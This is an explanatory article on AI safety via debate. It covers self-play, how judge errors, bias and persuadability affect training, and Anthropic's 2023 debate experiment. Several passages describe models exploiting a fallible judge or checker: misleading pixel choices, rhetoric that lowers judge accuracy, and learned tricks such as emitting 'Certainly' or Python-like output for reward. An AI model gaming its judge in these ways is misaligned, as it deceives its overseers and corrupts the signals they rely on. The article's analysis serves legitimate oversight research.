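# AI safety via debate as self-play with a fallible judge

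## How debate turns self-play into a method of supervision

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two copies of an AI model argue about an answer, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the proposal at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It uses self-play, the training method behind the programs that surpassed human champions at Go and chess. The rules of those games determine who wins, but a debate relies on the decision of a judge who can be wrong.

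### Self-play and its curriculum

Self-play means training a model by having it play against copies of itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the method to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. The best-known program trained this way is AlphaZero, from Google's laboratory DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training it separately on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

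AlphaZero begins with a neural network whose parameters are random. For any board position the network puts out a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a guess at the final result, *v*. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to play out many continuations, and returns a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends. Then the rules score the final position: *z* is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the quantity

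*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the guess towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games, and the cycle continues for 700,000 training steps. The loop uses no human knowledge of the game except the rules. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against it.

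Self-play works partly because a copy of oneself is never too strong or too weak an opponent. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can hardly tell a good move from a bad one by its result. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, called this matching of opponents a natural curriculum and showed it with simulated bodies that wrestled, blocked each other and took penalty kicks. Apart from an early phase of extra rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward, the bodies trained mostly on winning and losing. They learned to duck, tackle and fool their opponents without exercises designed to teach those skills. The difficulty rose because the opponent improved along with the player, which is what "implicit curriculum" means here.

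The preference for equal opponents has some mathematical support. Common training algorithms compare each result with the average, so a model learns nothing if every attempt earns the same reward. If a model wins with probability *w* and earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the variance of its reward is *w*(1 − *w*). This is 0.25 when *w* is 0.5, 0.09 when *w* is 0.9, and about 0.01 when *w* is 0.99. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses this variance to measure how much a model can learn from a question, and *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the learning signal that is proportional to it. For GRPO, a widely used algorithm, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a steeper fall. When rewards are free of error, the step size is proportional to [*w*(1 − *w*)]^(3/2), so a question the model gets right nine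 times in ten moves it about a fifth as fast as one it gets right half the time.

These three works are about language models practicing on problems with checkable answers, but a win over an opponent is the same kind of reward. Self-play between evenly matched copies keeps *w* near one half without anyone having to select the problems. The formula assumes that results vary because of what the player did. If they varied only by chance, as in a coin toss, *w* could still be near one half, but the player would not improve.

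Self-play has known problems even when the rules are perfect. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that training can go in circles, with a player losing the ability to beat its own earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues found that when each agent trained only against the newest version of its opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing opponents at random from older versions worked much better. AlphaZero, however, trained successfully by always playing its latest version against itself.

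### The debate game

Irving and colleagues wanted this engine for a problem in supervision. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip but can tell a good one from a bad one. For harder work even that fails, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw. But its objection may be flawed too, and then somebody has to point *that* out. Carry the series on and the result is a debate, which in its simplest form goes like this:

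1. Both players see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who has won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge's instructions could be as simple as picking the debater who said the most useful true thing. After training, the user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without running the debate.

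"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked a different winner after each statement. The debate ends when one player has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments about every destination, which is far too large for the judge to read. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both players chose their statements well. If Bob were too weak a player to think of the expedited passport, the judge would choose Alaska for a bad reason.

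Go has the same structure. When AlphaZero chooses a move, nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether it is the best one. But a second copy can show a countermove, the first can answer that, and at the end of the game even a novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues therefore remarked that AlphaZero is already an instance of debate, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. They took this as a reason to be confident that debate could reach superhuman performance.

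The analogy supports a slightly weaker claim. In Go, the rules settle who won, so a program that wins more games is a better player. Having a win condition that nobody can dispute is one way in which games are, as the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine, "a very, very unusual thing." In a debate, the judge's verdict decides who wins, but people care whether the answer is true. AlphaZero therefore gives us reason to expect that self-play will make debaters very good at winning the judge's verdict, but not necessarily at giving true answers.

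### The central claim

The proposal needs an assumption about judges to link winning a debate to being right. Irving and colleagues state this assumption as their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

*AI safety via debate* illustrates the method with a game that people at OpenAI played informally. Two players see a photograph of a cat, and the judge does not. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its center. Bob, who has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts and any earlier lies. Each player may also reveal one real pixel to the judge, so the argument can end at something the judge sees directly. The honest player usually won.

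*AI safety via debate* sets out three hopes for what would follow if the claim holds. The first is that both players would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. The second is that some form of self-play would find such an equilibrium, or come close to one, and that training would be stable around it. The third is that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason not to use debate.

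*AI safety via debate* itself gives good reasons for doubt. Whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a lie that fits the judge's beliefs may be easy to tell and hard to refute. No theorem supports the second hope either. Training could cycle, with both players learning honesty and forgetting how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one starts lying again and wins. Real training also stops before equilibrium, and nobody had shown that nearly optimal play is nearly honest.

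Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players whenever both are honest, but thought this would make things worse. No one has a definition of honesty that the reward could use, so the two players could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded. The zero-sum rule gives each player a reason to expose the other's lies. It does not force either player to lie, because both may defend the same answer.

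### What the theorem assumes about the judge

The 2018 proposal also came with a theorem, which shows how far a limited judge could reach in principle. Replace the person with a fast computer program *H*, "fast" meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. On its own, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one player may hand it a solution to check, it reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Let the players alternate, and the verdict under optimal play becomes a statement of the form

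∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … *H*(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on, until *H* decides for her. With polynomially many turns, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie below 50, and to keep her total she has to overstate the count either below 50 or above it. Bob points to the half she overstated, and she splits it again. After about seven such steps, they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

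The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally and that the judge is an algorithm, chosen to suit the problem, that always evaluates the end of the debate correctly. But in the example, the judge checks one number, and a mistake about that number would let Alice win even though her total was false. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy. They suppose that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and leave open whether people are above it. OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, says more bluntly that humans "might simply be poor judges."

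In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observed that the original framework also requires an honest player able to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest player needs only polynomially many steps.

### A first test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players see an image. One declares the true digit and the other a false one, and then they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in total. The pixels are real and nonzero (part of the pen stroke), but the liar may choose them to mislead. The judge sees only these pixels, and the player whose digit it scores higher wins.

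The judge was a classifier that the experimenters had trained beforehand to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and it stayed fixed during the games. They argued that training the judge and players together would spoil the test, because it would use knowledge of the truth that would not be available in a real debate.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, claims declared first |
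|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest player won. When claims were declared first, the liar could try each of the nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed, so the gain does not come from cutting ten options down to two. Most of the gain depends on declaring claims first. A liar who could adapt the claim to the pixels already revealed did much better, and with four pixels and the honest player moving first, the honest player won on only 51.0% of images.

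This is encouraging for fallible judges, because debate raised a classifier's accuracy from about 60% to almost 90% without changing the classifier. But the experiment didn't train the players through self-play. The players were tree searches that could query the judge directly 10,000 times per move, which approximates perfect play against that particular judge. The remaining errors show that the search found and exploited the judge's weaknesses. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but in debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. *AI safety via debate* suggests this may be because players weren't allowed to show blank pixels, which an honest player could have used to disprove an 8.

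### Roles and measures

Later experiments usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues to the judge without an opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with human debaters and judges, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings, where the raters can't tell true from false. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

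A consultant that must argue for the wrong answer in half its sessions is a rather easy baseline to beat, though. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that model judges were then about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. Training the consultant on such verdicts would reinforce whatever answers it already tended to choose.

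The debaters' roles have changed as well. In much recent work, a proposer offers an answer and a critic argues against it or checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may also agree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both parts under different prompts. If a fraction *r* of the judge's votes goes to the proposer, the proposer earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. These rewards sum to one, but subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing which strategy is best, so the equilibria are the same.

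Splitting the roles can weaken the curriculum, which depends on even matches. In Go, the two sides do nearly the same job, and the second player gets 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. But solving a problem and criticizing a solution are different jobs, and one can be much easier than the other, so two players with identical weights may not be evenly matched.

When the game includes a proposer, judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can differ. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer, while proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, whatever the verdict. If a proposer solves 90 of 100 problems and the judge approves every answer, the judge is 90% accurate without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore grade the judge by a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect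 answers. A judge can also be perfectly accurate while the proposer solves only half the problems. Experiments that don't train the debaters can measure how good the verdicts are, but only a training run can show whether using those verdicts as rewards over thousands of games produces a model with better answers.

AlphaZero's designers never had to keep two such scores, because the rules of a game always determine the winner correctly. A debater that starts winning more often may have become better at finding true answers and exposing false ones, or it may have found a weakness in the judge like the one with the 8s and 9s. The win rate would look the same in both cases, so it can't show what the players are getting better at when the verdict can be wrong.

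## How random error, bias and persuadability change the game

The damage a judge's mistakes do to self-play depends mostly on whether the debaters can influence them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of language models trained with faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. A debater can learn nothing from errors that overturn one verdict in five purely by chance, but if the judge trusts long answers, the debater can learn to write them.

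Random error is any mistake that does not depend on what the players say. Fixed bias is a consistent preference for one role, position or speaking order. Persuadability is a tendency to be swayed by features of an argument that are unrelated to its truth. Real judges have all three, but simple formulas show why they affect training so differently. The values in the worked examples are illustrative.

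### Random error

Suppose a player would win a debate with probability *p* in front of a perfect judge, and the actual judge reverses the right verdict at random with probability *e*. The player can win by deserving the verdict and keeping it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *e*), or by deserving to lose and getting lucky, with probability (1 − *p*)*e*. The sum is

*p*′ = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

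As long as *e* is below one half, *p*′ rises with *p*, so a better strategy still wins more often. The formula shifts and shrinks every payoff in the same way, so the equilibria don't change. The opponent's chance of winning becomes 1 − *p*′, so the game also stays zero-sum.

The signal gets weaker, though. With *e* = 0.2, a player who would win 60% of its games with an error-free judge wins 56%, so its 10-point edge over chance becomes a 6-point edge. The win rate over *n* games has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*, so it takes about 100 games for a 10-point edge to be two standard errors above chance, and about 280 for a 6-point edge. In general, judge error multiplies the number of games needed by 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 2.8 for *e* = 0.2 and 25 for *e* = 0.4.

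A judge may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Rate or Fate?* covers this case by replacing 1 − 2*e* with *J*, which is one minus the rate of accepting wrong answers minus the rate of rejecting correct ones. Training improves the model when *J* is positive, drifts when it is zero and makes the model worse when it is negative. In theory, a positive *J* affects only the speed of learning, but real training runs end, so slower learning can leave the model worse at the finish. In the paper's coding experiments, models trained at *J* = 0.3 finished at 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct answers and at 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

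Other experiments also find that training can tolerate a good deal of error, within limits. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems while deliberately corrupting the test results. In one version, they reversed the results of all the model's attempts at a problem as a group. With 20% of these groups reversed, the model finished within one point of a model trained on clean results, and with 30% it was within about two. At 40% it did much worse. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

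The expected reward follows the same formula whether errors reverse the rewards for a whole group of attempts at a problem or for single attempts. But the training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Reversing a whole group occasionally teaches the opposite lesson, but the correct lessons outnumber the reversed ones. Reversing single attempts corrupts the comparisons within the group. Most of these experimental comparisons rest on one or two training runs, and tolerance for reversed rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards on 40% of questions reversed, against 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

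More votes can reduce random error. If nine judges each independently get 20% of debates wrong, their majority is wrong about 2% of the time, and the 6-point edge grows back to 9.6. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes as one remedy for weak human judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues instead sample a model judge eight times and use the average vote as the reward. Averaging leaves the edge at 6 points but reduces the variation around it.

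Votes help much less when judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that ask how one sentence bears on another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More judges of this kind would hardly help, because *n* can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. On 51 items all nine were wrong, and independence predicts fewer than one such item.

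The errors in eight votes from a single model probably overlap even more. Combining the votes reduces the error that varies from one sample to the next, but not the model's consistent errors, which a debater can learn.

### Fixed bias

The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0, about 0.75 for 1.1 and about 0.95 for 3. If one player has a skill advantage *s* and the judge has a bias *b* towards the first speaker, the more skilled player wins with probability σ(*s* + *b*) when it speaks first. Two identical copies have *s* = 0, so with *b* = 1.1 the first speaker wins about 75% of their games.

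Swapping the speaking order cancels this. If each player speaks first once, the skilled player's average chance is

[σ(*s* + *b*) + σ(*s* − *b*)] / 2

which is exactly one half when the players are equal and rises with *s*. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) uses the same device to make turn-based games symmetric, counting one game from each seat as a single game. The swap restores a fair comparison but not the full signal. Near *s* = 0, the average responds to a small gain in skill three quarters as strongly as it would with an unbiased judge if *b* is 1.1, and less than a fifth as strongly if *b* is 3. A judge who nearly always sides with the first speaker is hardly listening to either player.

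Irving and colleagues also proposed swapping seats, with the judge reading both debates before deciding who did better overall. Their two alternatives were to have the players speak simultaneously or to give the weaker seat bonus points, as in Go. Bonus points need a judge who gives graded scores, but Irving and colleagues noticed that random error can have a similar effect. If the first speaker is always slightly ahead, a judge with no random error awards them every game, while a noisier judge awards them perhaps 60%, so the players can still gain by improving.

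Swapping helps less with a proposer and a critic, because their jobs differ. Two models can take turns at both jobs, which makes the contest between them fair. But training compares a proposer's attempts with one another, and if the judge accepts nearly everything, nearly all the attempts earn the same reward. The implicit curriculum therefore stops as the win rate approaches 0 or 1. Consider a judge who accepts 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones, and another who accepts 55% and 45%. Both have *J* = 0.1. Suppose the proposer makes eight attempts at a problem, half its answers are correct, and the verdicts are independent. The lenient judge accepts all eight about 43% of the time, and the problem then provides no training signal. With the other judge, all eight verdicts agree less than 1% of the time.

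Judges differ in whether they lean toward accepting or rejecting answers, so one correction won't suit them all. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped two of their model judges mainly by making them reject more wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 leaned toward rejecting answers before it read any arguments, and debate helped it mainly by making it accept more correct ones.

Bias towards a particular answer is more serious, because players can choose what to defend. Suppose the truth adds 1.1 to the correct side and a popular misconception adds 2 to the wrong one. The correct side then wins with probability σ(1.1 − 2), or about 29%. If the experimenter assigns the sides and swaps them, the better debater still wins more often. But if the players choose their own answers, each wins more often by defending the misconception, whatever the other chooses. Self-play would end with both copies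 giving the same wrong answer and each winning half the games.

### Persuadability

Now let the players change the verdict by means unrelated to the truth. The correct side wins with probability

σ(*d* + *r*c − *r*i)

where *d* = 1.1 is the pull of the truth, *r*c is 1 if the correct side uses rhetoric and 0 if it argues plainly, and *r*i is the same for the incorrect side. "Rhetoric" here covers anything that wins votes without bearing on the answer, such as a confident tone or impressive formatting.

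If rhetoric only adds to a player's side and both debaters use it, the two terms cancel, and the correct side wins 75% of the time, as it would if both argued plainly. With a lone consultant, nothing cancels the rhetoric. The judge reaches the right answer with probability σ(2.1), or 89%, when the consultant defends that answer, and σ(0.1), or 52%, when the consultant defends the wrong one. If each happens half the time, accuracy falls from 75% to about 71%.

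Rhetoric cancels out only if both players have the same rhetoric available. If the critic can write at length while the proposer can only submit a solution in a set format, nothing offsets the critic's rhetoric. With half the proposals correct, accuracy is again about 71%, even though there are two players.

Rhetoric may also make the truth harder to see. A judge who reads two long technical arguments may miss the one line that settles the question. Suppose that any rhetoric, from either side, halves *d* to 0.55. The correct side's chances of winning are then:

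| | Incorrect side argues plainly | Incorrect side uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct side argues plainly** | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| **Correct side uses rhetoric** | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Rhetoric raises the correct side's chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.82 against a plain opponent, and from 0.39 to 0.63 against a rhetorical one. It also helps the incorrect side, whichever style the correct side uses. Both sides therefore use rhetoric, and the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to about 63%. Debate still beats consultancy, where accuracy would fall to about 61%, but both do worse than they would with plain arguments.

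This is the only equilibrium, and it would be the same if the 1 in the formula were any other positive number, so rhetoric does not have to be powerful. Rhetoric strengthens the incorrect side's case and weakens the correct side's, so the incorrect side gains by using it. Once the correct side's case is weakened anyway, that side gains by using rhetoric too. The rhetoric cancels and the accuracy is σ(0.55) again. The loss comes entirely from the damage to *d*, so a trick that sways few judges by itself can still lower accuracy if it makes arguments harder to check.

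Experiments on single models show how much the result can depend on which trick fools the judge. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Randomly reversing the checker's verdicts delayed learning, but at moderate rates had little effect on the final result. Then they made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, mostly kept doing correct arithmetic, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

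"Certainly" did not harm the arithmetic, but once every output contained it, every output earned full reward and there was nothing left to learn. An opponent would probably help here, because two debaters cannot both win, and the word gives neither an advantage once both use it. "Python" resembles the case in which rhetoric halves *d*, because the habit that earned the reward displaced the skill the reward was supposed to teach. An opponent who also benefits from the habit has no reason to discourage it.

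The checker's error rate before training does not predict any of this. Egashira and colleagues saw total collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers, because the model learned to produce the outputs that the checker misjudged. Whether a model learns such a trick depends on how often it already produces the trick by chance and how much reward it gets for doing so. Gupta and Joshi note that the models did not learn a planted trick that worked only half the time.

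### What win rates can show

Self-play scores don't show any of this. A model that plays a copy of itself and takes each side equally often wins 75% of its games on the correct side and 25% on the other, for an average of 50%. After both copies have learned rhetoric, it wins 63% and 37%, and the average is still 50% because exactly one copy wins each game.

Matches against an older version do show change. Researchers often summarize such cross-play as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated *D* points above its opponent wins with probability

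1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In the example, the rhetorical model beats its plain predecessor in 82% of games on the correct side and 61% on the wrong side. It wins 72% on average, which puts it about 160 Elo points ahead, even though it has made the judge less accurate. A model that has learned only to defend correct answers, and does so perfectly, wins all its games on the correct side but still only 25% on the wrong side. Its average is 62.5%, a lead of about 90 points, so Elo ranks it below the rhetorical model.

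Scores that use the known answers tell the two apart.

| Measure | Both copies argue plainly | Both copies use rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Elo lead over the plain version | 0 | about 160 |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 63% |
| Truth advantage | 50 points | 27 points |

The truth advantage is the win rate when defending the correct answer minus the win rate when defending a wrong one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also separates truth from winning in its formal definition of a debate. One function measures how far an answer deviates from the truth, and a separate rule decides who wins. Egashira and colleagues likewise plotted two curves for every run, the reward from the faulty checker and the reward a perfect checker would have given. A widening gap between them shows that the model is exploiting the checker's errors.

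These measurements have to continue throughout training, because the error rate changes with the players. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The measurements also require questions with known answers. Debate is meant for questions without them, so researchers have to test the judge on checkable questions and hope that it behaves similarly on the others.

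### Cycles

In the rhetoric example, self-play makes steady progress towards the wrong goal, since each version beats the one before. Training can also go in circles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each player *v* has a single rating *f*(*v*) and the result of a match between *v* and *w* depends only on *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). Self-play relies on the fact that, in such a game, a player that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Self-play fails in rock-paper-scissors because a player that switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its previous self every time without improving.

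Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. A single rating per player cannot represent this. If three players beat each other in a circle by equal margins, Elo's best fit gives them all the same rating, although every match has a clear favorite.

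Irving and colleagues worried that self-play could cycle, with honest debaters forgetting how to expose lies and a liar then returning. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, but can oscillate where players hide information, as in poker. A debate resembles chess if both players can read every statement. But the debaters in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues reason privately before they speak, and Irving and colleagues pointed out that even limited computing power makes an open game behave somewhat like a hidden one. The simultaneous speeches that Irving and colleagues suggested to correct speaking-order bias also hide each player's current move from the other.

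The judge can also add cycles, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested model judges for this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, about 4% of instructions produced a cycle when the three competing models clearly differed in quality, and about 8% did when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 20% of instructions produced cycles in both cases. Part of the cause was the judges' preference for answers in one position in the prompt. Self-play always matches similar players, the condition in which GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent. However, when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions and both orders of the answers, they found no cycles among 20 models, so these inconsistencies may slow training more than they misdirect it.

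The usual protection is to draw opponents from older versions of the player, as Bansal and colleagues did. Balduzzi and colleagues trained populations of players with different strengths, and these did much better than plain self-play at two games about dividing limited resources.

Another approach is to choose moves that do well against the whole history of play. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied debate as a repeated game. A player's regret is how much more it would have scored by using the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players keep their regret low, their average play over time approaches a form of equilibrium. When any sentence can be a move, a player can't efficiently guarantee low regret just by computing exact best responses to past play, but it can if it adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing its response. In trial debates, the noise improved the results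 in some settings. However, the guarantee applies to play averaged over the whole of training, and a developer would normally deploy the final model.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A program trained by self-play can be easy to beat even when the win condition is perfect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new program only to beat that copy, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, it lost 72%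 of the time.

The attacker loses to ordinary amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. This cycle includes one of the strongest players in the world, even though researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. Human experts could learn the attacker's strategy and use it to beat several top programs.

Fixing the weakness proved hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to the program's training. This cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but further training of the attacker raised it to as much as 92%. For the second, they alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won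 81% of its games against the final defender at a moderate search depth. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, but variants of the same attack beat it too.

With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. A player whose only opponent has the same strength and way of thinking may never explore positions that both misjudge.

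The rules of Go scored all these games correctly, so the fault lay with the players. Debate could have the same problem even with a flawless judge. If the proposer misses a certain kind of error, a critic with the same weights may miss it too, in which case the judge won't learn of it. Wang and colleagues' method suggests a test that self-play doesn't provide. Researchers could freeze a trained debater, train a new opponent only to beat it, and check against known answers whether the opponent wins by exposing mistakes or by making the judge accept false claims.

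## Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a judge trained alongside the debaters

If debaters learn to exploit a judge's errors, one remedy is to keep correcting the judge. The AI company Anthropic tried this in 2023, in the first experiment that trained language models to debate as a method of oversight. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a debater by self-play while training a second model to judge its debates, using questions with known answers. Both models started as fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. The debater got better at winning and the judge got better at finding the right answer, but the judge doesn't seem to have improved because the debater did.

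### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

The experiment required debaters that had more information than the judge. Two versions of the same model have roughly the same knowledge, so Radhakrishnan created the difference by hiding a text from the judge.

The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for which 22 hired writers wrote multiple-choice questions about texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three quarters of the texts were fiction, mostly science fiction. Some annotators read each text without a time limit and confirmed that the question had a single best answer. Five others had 40 seconds to search the text and another 5 to choose an answer. If most of those five chose wrongly, the question joined a hard subset, which makes up half of the 6,737 questions. The majority vote of three new, careful readers matched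 the official answer 93.5% of the time.

Radhakrishnan kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most plausible wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The debaters see the text, and each argues for one option. The judge sees only the question, the two options and the arguments.

Michael and colleagues used this hidden-passage task with human debaters, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used it with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The task is a convenient form of sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises an AI system on questions that experts can answer, so that experimenters can score the result. However, the debaters' only advantage over the judge is access to a text. A judge overseeing a more capable model would also have to follow reasoning that it couldn't have produced itself.

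The judge also needed something it could rely on, or the debaters could have invented a plot. Debaters therefore had to mark their quotations, and a program searched the story for each one and labeled it verified or unverified. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. Like the real pixels in the 2018 games, these are facts that neither side can fake.

Michael and colleagues allowed human debaters 250 characters of quotation per turn. Radhakrishnan set no limit, but would have added one if the debaters had begun copying out the story, which they didn't. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk that covered the same experiment, Bowman (2023) pointed out that a long enough debate on this task would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could then read it and ignore the arguments.

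The program can confirm that certain words occur in the story, but not that they support the debater's claim. One published debate is about where a character named Dan took another, Blote, in a flying machine. The correct answer is a prison. The debater arguing for a time machine factory could accurately quote a scene in which Dan finds "Time, Incorporated" in a directory. The other debater quoted the arrival, with its barred door and Dan's remark that "this is where they do time", but the program labeled this quotation unverified. The check was so strict that a harmless copying mistake could have caused this. The judge had instructions to distrust unverified quotations, and this one was the best evidence for the correct answer.

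### One statement each

Bowman and Tamera Lanham, another Anthropic researcher, had drafted a more ambitious plan that let the debaters and the judge converse freely and let the judge leave a debate undecided if neither side made a convincing case. But in earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single statement without seeing the other's, and required the judge to choose a side in every debate.

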